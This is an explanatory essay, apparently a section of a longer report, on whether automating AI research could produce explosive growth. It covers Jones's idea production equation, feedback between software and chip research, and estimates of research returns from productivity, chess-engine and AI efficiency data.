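Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) study that transition in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat research as a range of tasks divided between people and machines, and AI as a rise in the machines' share. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest kind of work limits total research output. They leave out duplication by setting λ to 1, and write φ for the exponent on A, so φ equals 1 − β.

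If φ is below 1, a single increase in the automated share leaves the economy with more ideas than it would otherwise have had, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If φ is exactly 1, as in Romer's equation, the same increase permanently raises the growth rate.

They then assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has much the same effect as a growing workforce. In the long run, ideas grow at a steady exponential rate, even though machines eventually do nearly every task. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, φ at 0.5, and machines taking over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, A grows by 4 per cent a year.

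Growth explodes when machines do every research task. The equation becomes

dA/dt = K A^φ

where K is the stock of machines, which the economy adds to by investing part of its output. Better ideas raise output, output pays for machines, and machines find ideas. Aghion and colleagues prove that this system reaches infinity in finite time if φ is above zero. They call singular growth a "Type II" explosion, and super-exponential growth that isn't singular "Type I".

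Their Type I example automates the production of goods instead, while technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Suppose each dollar of capital initially produces 30 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. The economy grows by 2 per cent a year at first, by 8 per cent once technology has doubled, and by 20 per cent once it has doubled again.

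The condition that φ is above zero is demanding, because it requires β to be below 1. If λ is 1 and r is one third, as in the economy-wide finding Trammell cited, β is 3 and φ is −2. Automating all research would then produce roughly linear growth. But if machines also made all the goods, output would be proportional to A times K, and under the same equations it would reach infinity for any value of β. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on how much of the rest of the economy is automated, as well as on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

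Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of their goods-production model depends on how one specifies the progress of automation, and they write that they "do not have strong priors" about this. They treat automation as given from outside the model, and they carry the constant yearly fraction over to research because it had produced balanced growth in the goods model. The steady 4 per cent growth in the example results partly from that choice. If machines took over tasks faster as A rose, growth would accelerate before automation was complete.

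There is a better argument for assuming that tasks are poor substitutes. If machines could easily replace researchers, ordinary investment in machines would lead to explosive growth even without further automation. Growth has not exploded, which is evidence against easy substitution, at least for past machines.

### Research fields that feed one another

An AI company benefits from progress in chips as well as in its own software, and better AI can speed up both. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) extended Jones's equation to a network of research fields in which progress in one field can speed up progress in others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same framework in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and describe its central condition, which depends on a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage change in the speed of progress in one field when the level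 of another rises by 1 per cent. Growth can accelerate by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

Two fields are enough to show what this means. Let AI do all the research in software and chip design, and let the amount of AI labour be software efficiency times chip performance, with a fixed number of chips. Take λ as 0.6 in both fields, and β as 1 for software and 1.2 for chips. The feedback matrix is then:

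| Change in the speed of progress in | from 1% better software | from 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Chips | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Software has a growth exponent of 0.6 when chips are held fixed, and chips have an exponent of 0.4 when software is held fixed, so neither field can sustain even exponential growth alone. But if software improves by 1 per cent and chips by 0.85 per cent, software progress speeds up by 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11 per cent, and chip progress by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94 per cent. Both growth rates rise because the percentage increase in each field's speed is about 1.11 times the percentage increase in its level, a factor equal to the dominant eigenvalue.

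If software starts out growing at 100 per cent a year and chips at 83 per cent, software rises a thousandfold in five years, and both become infinite in year 10. With chips fixed, the thousandfold rise takes 37 years. In this example, the eigenvalue condition is that the returns to research in the two fields, 0.6 and 0.5, add up to more than 1. An estimate of r for software alone could therefore miss an explosion.

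The links between fields matter as much as the returns within them. If each field contributed half as much to the other, both off-diagonal entries would be 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.82, and growth would slow down. The example also favors faster growth by assuming that every chip is upgraded as soon as the design improves, whereas factories take years to build and chips take time to make.

The explosive model of Aghion, Jones and Jones is a special case in which ideas and machines take the place of the two fields. With φ at 0.5, its dominant eigenvalue is 1.28. Higher output can also pay for more research, and Cunningham and colleagues work out what this adds for AI by splitting the feedback into three parts, which together must exceed 1:

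- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for the computing power and data used in training.
- The extra output also pays for computing power to run experiments and AI researchers.

Suppose the three parts come to 0.80, 0.14 and 0.12. The purely technical loop is too weak by itself, but the total is 1.06, so growth accelerates. Output here can mean a single AI company's revenue, which can pay for more chips long before AI visibly affects national income. This added realism requires a modeller to estimate five more elasticities. The calculation also assumes that stocks of computing power and data grow in proportion to output, as capital does in standard growth models.

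### What the derivations leave open

Part of this theory doesn't depend on a power law. In any smooth model, one can multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and add the products to tell whether the growth rate is currently rising. Cunningham and colleagues use Jones's model this way without assuming its elasticities are constant. In the example with p = 1.1, the stock of ideas contributes 0.5 and AI labour contributes 0.6. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raised useful research ability by only half a per cent, AI labour would contribute 0.3, and the total of 0.8 would be too low for acceleration.

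Forecasting a thousandfold rise also requires assuming that λ and β stay constant throughout. Growth economists have a reason to assume this in their own field, because if productivity and research effort both grow at steady exponential rates, each 1 per cent rise in productivity must always require the same percentage increase in effort. With λ constant, only a power of A has this property, so a long period of steady growth supports the power law. But at 1.5 per cent a year, productivity rises only about fourfold in a century, which is a little over two doublings, and a thousandfold rise takes ten. Philippon's finding that productivity grows linearly rather than exponentially weakens the support even over the observed range.

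The record for AI itself covers a wider range. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, which means efficiency doubled more than nine times. However, people directed nearly all of that research, and the new equation describes research that people don't direct.

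A model of how researchers find ideas could supply the missing justification. In one such model, researchers try possible designs at random and keep the best one. If the quality of designs follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good designs are relatively common, the quality of the best design found rises as a power of the number tried. This leads exactly to Jones's equation with λ equal to 1. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding designs are much rarer, each doubling of the number tried adds only a fixed amount to the quality of the best one. The elasticity then falls as A rises, and even fully automated research slows down.

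So random search justifies the power law only for one kind of distribution, and nobody has measured how the quality of undiscovered AI designs is distributed. An explosion requires r to exceed 1. In the Pareto version, that means the best design found must more than double in quality whenever the number tried doubles, which implies a distribution so unequal that its average is infinite.

Real researchers don't search at random, and they often combine ideas they already have. Jones observes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* that state-of-the-art growth models largely omit this insight, and his *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) includes it. With 20 ingredients there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of a trillion is about twice as good as the best of a million, so doubling the ingredients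 still doubles A. But this is true only if people or machines can sort through all the combinations. The search model therefore leads to different growth equations depending on how quality is distributed and how easily researchers can test ideas.

An elasticity can also fall because AI improves only part of a process. Cunningham and colleagues consider two algorithms that are both needed for training, where AI can help improve only one. If each starts out using half the computing power, a 1 per cent improvement in the algorithm AI works on initially raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once that algorithm is ten times better, the same improvement adds only 0.09 per cent, and overall efficiency can never double however good the algorithm becomes. They expect AI progress to come in such "growth spurts", and under a model with constant elasticities, the beginning of a spurt would look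 like the beginning of an explosion.

### Objections from growth economists

Trammell told Epoch AI that work on AI and growth has relied too heavily on the Jones model. His main complaint is that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so they finish a year's work in a little over two hours. Trammell gives the example of an assembly line, which engineers can improve only so much in five minutes, however many of them there are.

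This doesn't make the equation a safe upper limit for slower periods. People duplicate work partly because they communicate slowly and see only part of a large project. Trammell suggests that AI systems could grow into larger, fully integrated minds rather than more numerous separate ones, which would reduce duplication. A λ estimated from human researchers could therefore be too low for AI at first, but far too high once research labour has increased enormously.

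β is uncertain for a different reason. Trammell once thought that ideas were becoming harder to find at an increasing rate, because Kremer's data for the distant past show no such effect and modern data show a strong one. He now doubts the comparison. Most growth in the distant past meant supporting more people, while modern growth consists mainly of new and better goods. He also cites work by the economist James Bessen suggesting that companies increasingly spend research money on taking business from one another. If a retailer spends billions to win customers from a rival that is nearly as good, research spending rises but output hardly does. In the data, this looks the same as ideas becoming harder to find. It is less of a problem for estimates that measure software efficiency directly, since the computing power a task needs doesn't depend on which company profits.

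Jones's evidence against the scale effect has another possible explanation. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, and its researchers spread out among them. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before, and growth stays steady even though ideas are no harder to find. An AI company could instead put all its new researchers on one product. For that product β would be zero, and with λ at 0.6 the growth exponent would be 1.6. If the researchers spread out as they did before, the exponent would be 1. Steady past growth is therefore consistent with either exponent.

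In other models, called Schumpeterian, the incentive to innovate limits growth. A company pays for research only if it expects to profit before a competitor overtakes it, so innovations can't come too quickly. Trammell sees signs of this in the market for language models, where customers soon switch to whichever is better. Schumpeterian models usually treat research as something that money buys, and in their simplest form automating research changes nothing. Trammell thinks that goes too far and that Jones's account is closer to the truth if one has to choose. Even so, the need to expect a profit is a reason to doubt that companies would keep paying for ever faster progress merely because the technology allowed it.

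Trammell is also less convinced than he was by models that divide work into tasks. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI gave him the example of a person who has to write an email and then discuss it on a call. AI might write the email faster, but the person would have to study it before the call, so writing it herself would be quicker. A task model would predict a large gain in productivity where there is none. Trammell also suspects that economists built the theory to suit the data, because the earliest task model appeared in 1998, a year after a large database of occupational tasks. This is doubtful, because Aghion and colleagues note that Joseph Zeira, who created the 1998 model, thought of its components as intermediate goods rather than tasks. Mishkin's example is the better argument, and it also applies to research, because the person who runs an experiment often needs to understand it to plan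 the next one.

### The case for a standard form

Trammell wants to keep the Jones model, which he considers simple and insightful as long as nobody extrapolates too far from the data. Anson Ho, who interviewed him for Epoch AI, replied that thinking about AI almost necessarily means extrapolating a long way. This is a strong objection to forecasting dates with the model. It matters less for working out what an explosion would require, which is mainly what Ord and Davidson and colleagues used the equations to do.

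A standard form also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. The explosive case of Hanson's 1998 list of ideas, where each further success takes 5 per cent more work, is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0.51. Yudkowsky's claim that gradual growth would have to pass through a narrow keyhole becomes a claim that λ and β are unlikely to be nearly equal. In 1998 and 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had no common quantities to argue about. With Jones's equation, they could have asked how much faster a field progresses when its workforce doubles, and looked for cases.

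But the notation shows only the assumptions that have a symbol. Readers can easily see that β might be 0.5 or 3, but they may miss the assumptions that parallel research has no limit and that β stays constant as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the form of the function linking people, AI and experiments to algorithmic progress, because it depends on how much extra intelligence helps and on how AI researchers differ from human ones. They propose measuring the elasticities directly and tracking them over time. This could show whether AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration, without anyone having to choose a power law, but not how long the acceleration would last.

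## Can the exponent be estimated from data?

When AI does all the research, Jones's equation produces accelerating growth if the return to research, r, is above 1. Economists can estimate r from past research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew. For the US economy, they get about 0.3. For software, the central estimates run from about 0.8 to 3.5, so growth could either slow down or accelerate. The growth exponent also depends on β, which is usually harder to estimate than r.

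### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method applies when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known estimates in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). For the US economy, they measured A as total factor productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

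Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed these data in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got about 0.32, assuming that λ is 1. If r is 0.32, research effort has to rise almost ninefold to double productivity.

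Erdil and colleagues then tested whether the data support the equation itself. They added random shocks to it and looked for the values of λ and β that made the actual history most probable. Their estimate of r was again about 0.25. But when they refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. A standard test could not rule out that λ is zero, meaning that research effort has no effect (p = 0.13). Researchers probably do raise productivity, but the evidence for that has to come from outside this data set.

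λ and β are hard to estimate separately because productivity and research effort rose together. Their correlation was 0.974, so 67 years of data separate λ from β only about as well as three independent observations would. Any pair of values in which β is about 3.65 times λ matches the two average growth rates. If λ is 1, β is 3.65 and full automation of research would give an exponent p of −1.65. If λ is 0.2, β is 0.73 and p is 0.47. Both are fizzles, but growth is slower than linear in the first case and close to quadratic in the second.

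Bloom and colleagues knew that research effort was hard to measure. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not construct a series that covered all the kinds of research that had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. They reported only the cases in which they had the most confidence. Other critics have argued that Bloom and colleagues' results are sensitive to reasonable changes in the measure of effort, especially for Moore's law. The exponent of about 1.8 that corrects Moravec's model depends on the same chip data, so it has the same weakness.

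### A chess program with a detailed record

Software is more directly relevant to the question, and the open-source chess engine Stockfish has unusually good records. Its developers test proposed changes on a network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as their measure of research effort and had 255 measurements of the engine's strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted chess ratings into efficiency by asking how much faster a computer would have to run the old version to match the new one. By their conversion, a gain of about 99 rating points equals a doubling of speed.

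They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. Here they could reject a λ of zero (p = 0.004). They also fitted two versions of the equation, one in which effort matters and one in which it doesn't, to the first 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the first version as under the second, which is modest support for the view that effort matters.

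Dividing the growth rates gives a very different estimate of r. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the ratio is 2.4. But dividing the rates is only valid if efficiency could keep growing at 55 per cent a year while testing grows at 23 per cent. Under the fitted equation, that growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year, so Stockfish's faster pace would fall as improvements became harder to find.

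An error of this size changes the kind of growth the model predicts. Suppose an AI took over all the research on such a program and efficiency started out growing at 100 per cent a year. With the fitted values, p is 0.92 and a thousandfold improvement takes about nine years. With the same λ but an r of 2.4, p is 1.23 and the same improvement takes three and a half years. Efficiency then becomes infinite within another year.

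Even the better estimate does not show that chess software would fizzle, because 0.825 is little more than one standard error below 1. The developers may also have run more tests when they expected progress, in which case the correlation partly reflects the effect of expected progress on effort. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing effort, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one. Because they counted tests rather than people, their r describes the effect of running more experiments, not of adding researchers.

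### Four fields with one observation each

For most software there is no such record, only an estimate of how much efficiency improved over ten or twenty years. Erdil and colleagues analysed four fields of this kind with Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values and use the data to narrow it. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

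| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, concerns the amount of training data rather than computing power. Logic solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

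Before using the data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90 per cent probability of lying between 0.03 and 37, so a single observation narrowed the range a great deal. But one observation can't show whether Jones's equation fits the field, and the ranges are valid only if it does. It also provides almost no information about λ on its own. In computer vision the range for λ was 0.29 to 6.0, although duplicated work should keep it at or below 1.

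All four medians are above 1, which seems to favour an explosion, but the underlying figures are weakly supported. The doubling time for logic solvers comes from a paper that concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The highest value of r in the table therefore depends on a rough comparison rather than a direct measurement of efficiency.

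The result for computer vision is sensitive to the count of researchers. An r of about 1.45 with a nine-month doubling time implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold each year. If true research effort had grown 2.5-fold, r would be about 1. The count covers only authors who worked on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and this group was tiny in 2012. Many of its members probably came from older kinds of vision research, so the count may overstate the growth in total effort. But it also leaves out the rapid growth in the computing power available to them for experiments, which could make it an underestimate.

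### From old software to AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use these results to estimate r for AI itself in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measure research effort by its cumulative total, so ten people working for a month count the same as one person working for ten months. This amounts to setting λ to 1 in Jones's equation, and they acknowledge that it ignores duplicated work.

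They give computer vision the most weight of the fields in the table because, like language models, it relies on deep learning. They also cite preliminary unpublished work by Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models. As a cruder check, they estimate r for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise readers to be especially cautious about this figure.

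Measuring AI efficiency is no easier than counting researchers. One study that Forethought cites found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. For the same growth in effort, a halving time of 5 months gives an r almost three times as high as a halving time of 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months, though part of this drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running models.

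Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward for two reasons. First, developers also improve finished models through further training, better prompts and additional tools, and these gains multiply the gains in basic training. Anthropic informally estimated that they were equivalent to tripling computing power each year, about the same as the gains from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson think including them could raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, new capabilities could raise r by another factor of two, because efficiency measures only track the computing power needed to do what earlier models could already do. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

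Both adjustments have some basis, but they may overlap. The report gives training models on human feedback and prompting them to reason step by step as examples of new capabilities, but both are also ways of improving a finished model. The first adjustment also assumes that research effort on improving finished models grew no faster than effort on basic training. Work on finished models is newer and started from a smaller base, so its workforce may well have grown faster.

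The last adjustment lowers the estimate. Computing power for experiments grew throughout the period, and some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to people may have come from that growth. If AI took over the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, this contribution would stop growing. But they expect better software to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers to design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. They therefore lower the range only to about 0.5 to 2.

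On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is exactly 1. If software initially takes a month to double, then with an r of 0.5 it improves in a straight line, reaching 13 times its starting level after a year. With an r of 2, it becomes infinite after about three and a half months. Where the two ends of the range fall relative to 1 depends less on the original data than on three rough factors of two. Even at the lower end, software would improve quickly compared with most technologies. Forethought calculates that at an r of 0.7, it would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further.

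Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its whole history and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures also imply an r of about 5. An r above 1 is therefore not unusual for computing, though it would be extraordinary for the whole economy. The hardware values are probably somewhat too high, because factory experience and economies of scale also made chips cheaper.

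### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Because only the current elasticities determine whether growth is accelerating by itself, Cunningham and colleagues can estimate the feedback without knowing the full equation for research. They divide the loop into three parts that researchers could measure separately, and growth accelerates if

r × u × v > 1

Here v is the percentage rise in AI capability from 1 per cent better algorithms, and u is the percentage rise in effective research effort from 1 per cent more capability. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms therefore raises effective research effort by u × v per cent, which eventually improves algorithms by a further r × u × v per cent. When r × u × v is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

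One estimate of r uses a 2024 study's finding that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, as staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are about equal, so r is about 1. This r measures the return to people and computing power together, unlike the estimates that counted only people.

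Estimating v requires a scale for capability. Here, capability is defined as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests. A one-point rise in the score therefore multiplies capability by about 2.7. Across past models, the score rose by about 6.5 points whenever training compute rose 2.7-fold. If better algorithms help as much as more compute, v is about 6.5, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

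Nobody has measured u, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate the value it would need:

1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u > 0.15

One more point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

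To estimate the actual value, they start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding assistant, Claude Code. At that time studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and the product is

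1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

On these numbers, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. The engineers would have had to become almost twelve times as productive for the product to average 1 over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Engineering is also only part of research, so total research effort must have risen by less. Both points suggest that the 9 per cent is an overestimate for the whole period. The comparison is also loose because the engineers' answers come from the report on Claude Mythos Preview, not from a survey about Opus 4.8.

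But 9 per cent is an average, and the condition depends on the current value. If AI first helped only with small tasks and later with whole projects, most of the gain came near the end. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the current value of u would be 0.17 and the product 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect of each point has probably been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

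### How far the inputs could move the product

The next table changes one input at a time. The growth rates are either estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list or the low end of their ranges.

| Assumption changed | r | u | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.087 | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 0.087 | 0.21 |
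| Research effort grows twofold a year | 1.6 | 0.087 | 0.89 |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 1 | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| Half of the fourfold gain came in the last four points | 1 | 0.17 | 1.13 |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that includes improvements to finished models as well as basic training, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. With v at 6.5, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year to the index even if training compute stayed constant. Compute has also been growing, yet it took more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a model to score 16 points higher. Either efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold a year or v is lower than 6.5, and either would lower the product.

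Recent growth in research effort could also lower r. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running AI systems made up 5 per cent of research costs and grew at that pace for a year, r would fall from 1 to about 0.7, unless efficiency also began to grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know what share of spending it represents and their efficiency figure predates it.

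A second way to estimate u is from spending. A company that spends its research budget efficiently gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each input. The share of the budget that goes to running AI systems then measures how much a 1 per cent increase in AI labour adds to research effort. u is this share multiplied by the value of better AI labour relative to more of it, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3.

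Reaching a u of 0.087 this way would require companies to spend between 29 and 58 per cent of their research budgets on running AI systems, and reaching the threshold would require at least 51 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, so the spending method gives a much lower product than the other method. This supports their suspicion that the engineers exaggerated, though the figure of 0.15 to 0.3 combines studies of different tasks and models and may be out of date, since it rests on work from 2023.

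### What laboratories could measure

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues listed useful figures that they think companies could safely publish.

| Quantity | What outsiders know now | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several model sizes |
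| Research staff | Total headcount grew two- to threefold a year | Numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
| Experiments | About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Spending by research area and year |
| Running AI systems for research | Almost nothing | Spending by research area and year |
| Effect of AI on research | Workers' own estimates, from 1.4-fold to fourfold | Randomised trials, and results of AI working alone on real training problems |

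They also want companies to publish their total research spending along with an index of research prices, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages don't. These records would greatly reduce the errors in measured research effort. They would help less with measuring efficiency, which has no single true value because a new technique may save a large model much more computing power than a small one.

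More years of the same smooth growth would hardly help to separate λ from β. With a correlation as high as in the US productivity data, another 67 years would add about as much information as three independent observations. An experiment could help much more, because the experimenter decides how much effort each project gets. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with double the researchers, double the computing power, or both. They mainly want to learn how well one input can replace the other, but the answers would also bear on the growth exponent.

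For example, if doubling both inputs makes research 1.52 times as fast, λ is 0.6. If r is 1.4, β is then 0.43 and p is 1.17. Neither the experiment nor the growth record could give this result alone. An experiment lasting a few months can't show how much harder research becomes over many doublings. A test on separate teams would probably overestimate λ for a whole company, because it would miss much of the duplicated work between teams.

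Having to assume steady growth is a weakness, but the assumption may become unnecessary if AI starts to change research quickly. Effort and efficiency would then stop rising at constant rates, so simple division would give wrong answers, as it did for chess. But detailed monthly records from such a period could make it possible to estimate λ and β separately. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring r outside steady growth as future work.

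A deeper problem is whether figures from human research apply to AI. To use the historical value of r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, AI systems and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, and that efficiency responds to this quantity the same way regardless of the mix. One test they cite suggests otherwise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found some cheap improvements, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent gain.

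The agents' curve came from a single run, and later models may get further before they run out of ideas. Still, the curve shows why a value of r estimated from people could be too high for AI. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would produce direct evidence. But as Ord argues, a measurement at today's level could not show what happens at much higher levels.

The efficiency record has a similar limitation, because researchers usually infer efficiency from the capability that computing power doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability, where T is training compute:

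capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. The two formulas give identical results as long as A and T rise together. If both are 10, capability is 100, and if both are 100, it is 10,000. But if T then stays at 100 while A rises to 10,000, capability reaches a million under the first formula and stays at 10,000 under the second.

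Recent evidence that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones counts against the first formula. It doesn't establish the second, because researchers may have concentrated on large models because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they might have looked for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, as some academic groups already do. A laboratory could test this by holding a team's training compute constant over several rounds of research and recording how much its models improve.

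## What if computing power or human work cannot be replaced?

Most estimates of the return to research treat people, AI systems and experiments as one quantity of research effort. Automation would greatly change their proportions, because a laboratory could copy AI researchers much faster than it could buy chips. A growth model therefore needs an equation for how the inputs combine. Two common equations give nearly the same result when research labour changes slightly, but their results differ by a factor of 500 when it rises a millionfold.

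### Cobb-Douglas and CES

Let L be research labour, human or artificial, K the computing power available for experiments, and F the research effort they produce together. Economists often start from the Cobb-Douglas form:

F = K^γ L^(1−γ)

The exponents γ and 1 − γ are elasticities, and they stay the same however much labour there is. Each doubling of labour, L, therefore multiplies F by the same factor, even if computing power stays fixed.

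The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, has one more number:

F = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to staff by σ per cent. As σ approaches 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements and one input stays fixed, output cannot exceed a certain level, however much the other input grows.

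Suppose K is fixed at 1 and the two inputs have equal weights. The table gives research output for different amounts of labour.

| Research labour L | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 10.4 | 31.6 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.999998 | 23.6 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

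At L = 1, labour's elasticity is 0.5 in every column. With data from only the first doubling of L, researchers would have to measure research output to within about 6 per cent to tell a σ of 0.5 from Cobb-Douglas. But with σ at 0.5, labour's elasticity falls to 0.09 at L = 10 and to one millionth in the last row, where output is still just under 2.

Whitfill and Wu put both forms into Jones's equation and assume that AI can do all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. If labour and computing power are substitutes, growth explodes when the return to research exceeds 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, the return to research multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. If the inputs are complements, research effort approaches a ceiling, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. They find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers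 would then be enough to cause an explosion.

In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and research needing only labour, the growth exponent was 1.1, and software that started out growing at 100 per cent a year rose a thousandfold in five years. If research also needs a fixed stock of chips, with equal weights on labour and chips, the exponent under Cobb-Douglas is 0.8 and the same rise takes 15 years. If σ is 0.5 instead, the exponent starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.5, and the rise takes 41 years.

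### Four laboratories and two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four AI laboratories responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. In their first equation, the inputs are staff and raw computing power. It gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so staff could replace computing power fairly easily.

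Their second equation replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They measure this number by dividing research computing power by training computing power, so each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. With this equation, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

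Both answers come from the same trend, a fall in wages as a share of research spending. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending still rose, they were substituting it for labour. But the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If companies still spent a growing share on experiments, they presumably couldn't replace them with labour.

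Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each equation. The data for the first are better, but if it were right, adding training computing power to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, which changed completely. They found no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year.

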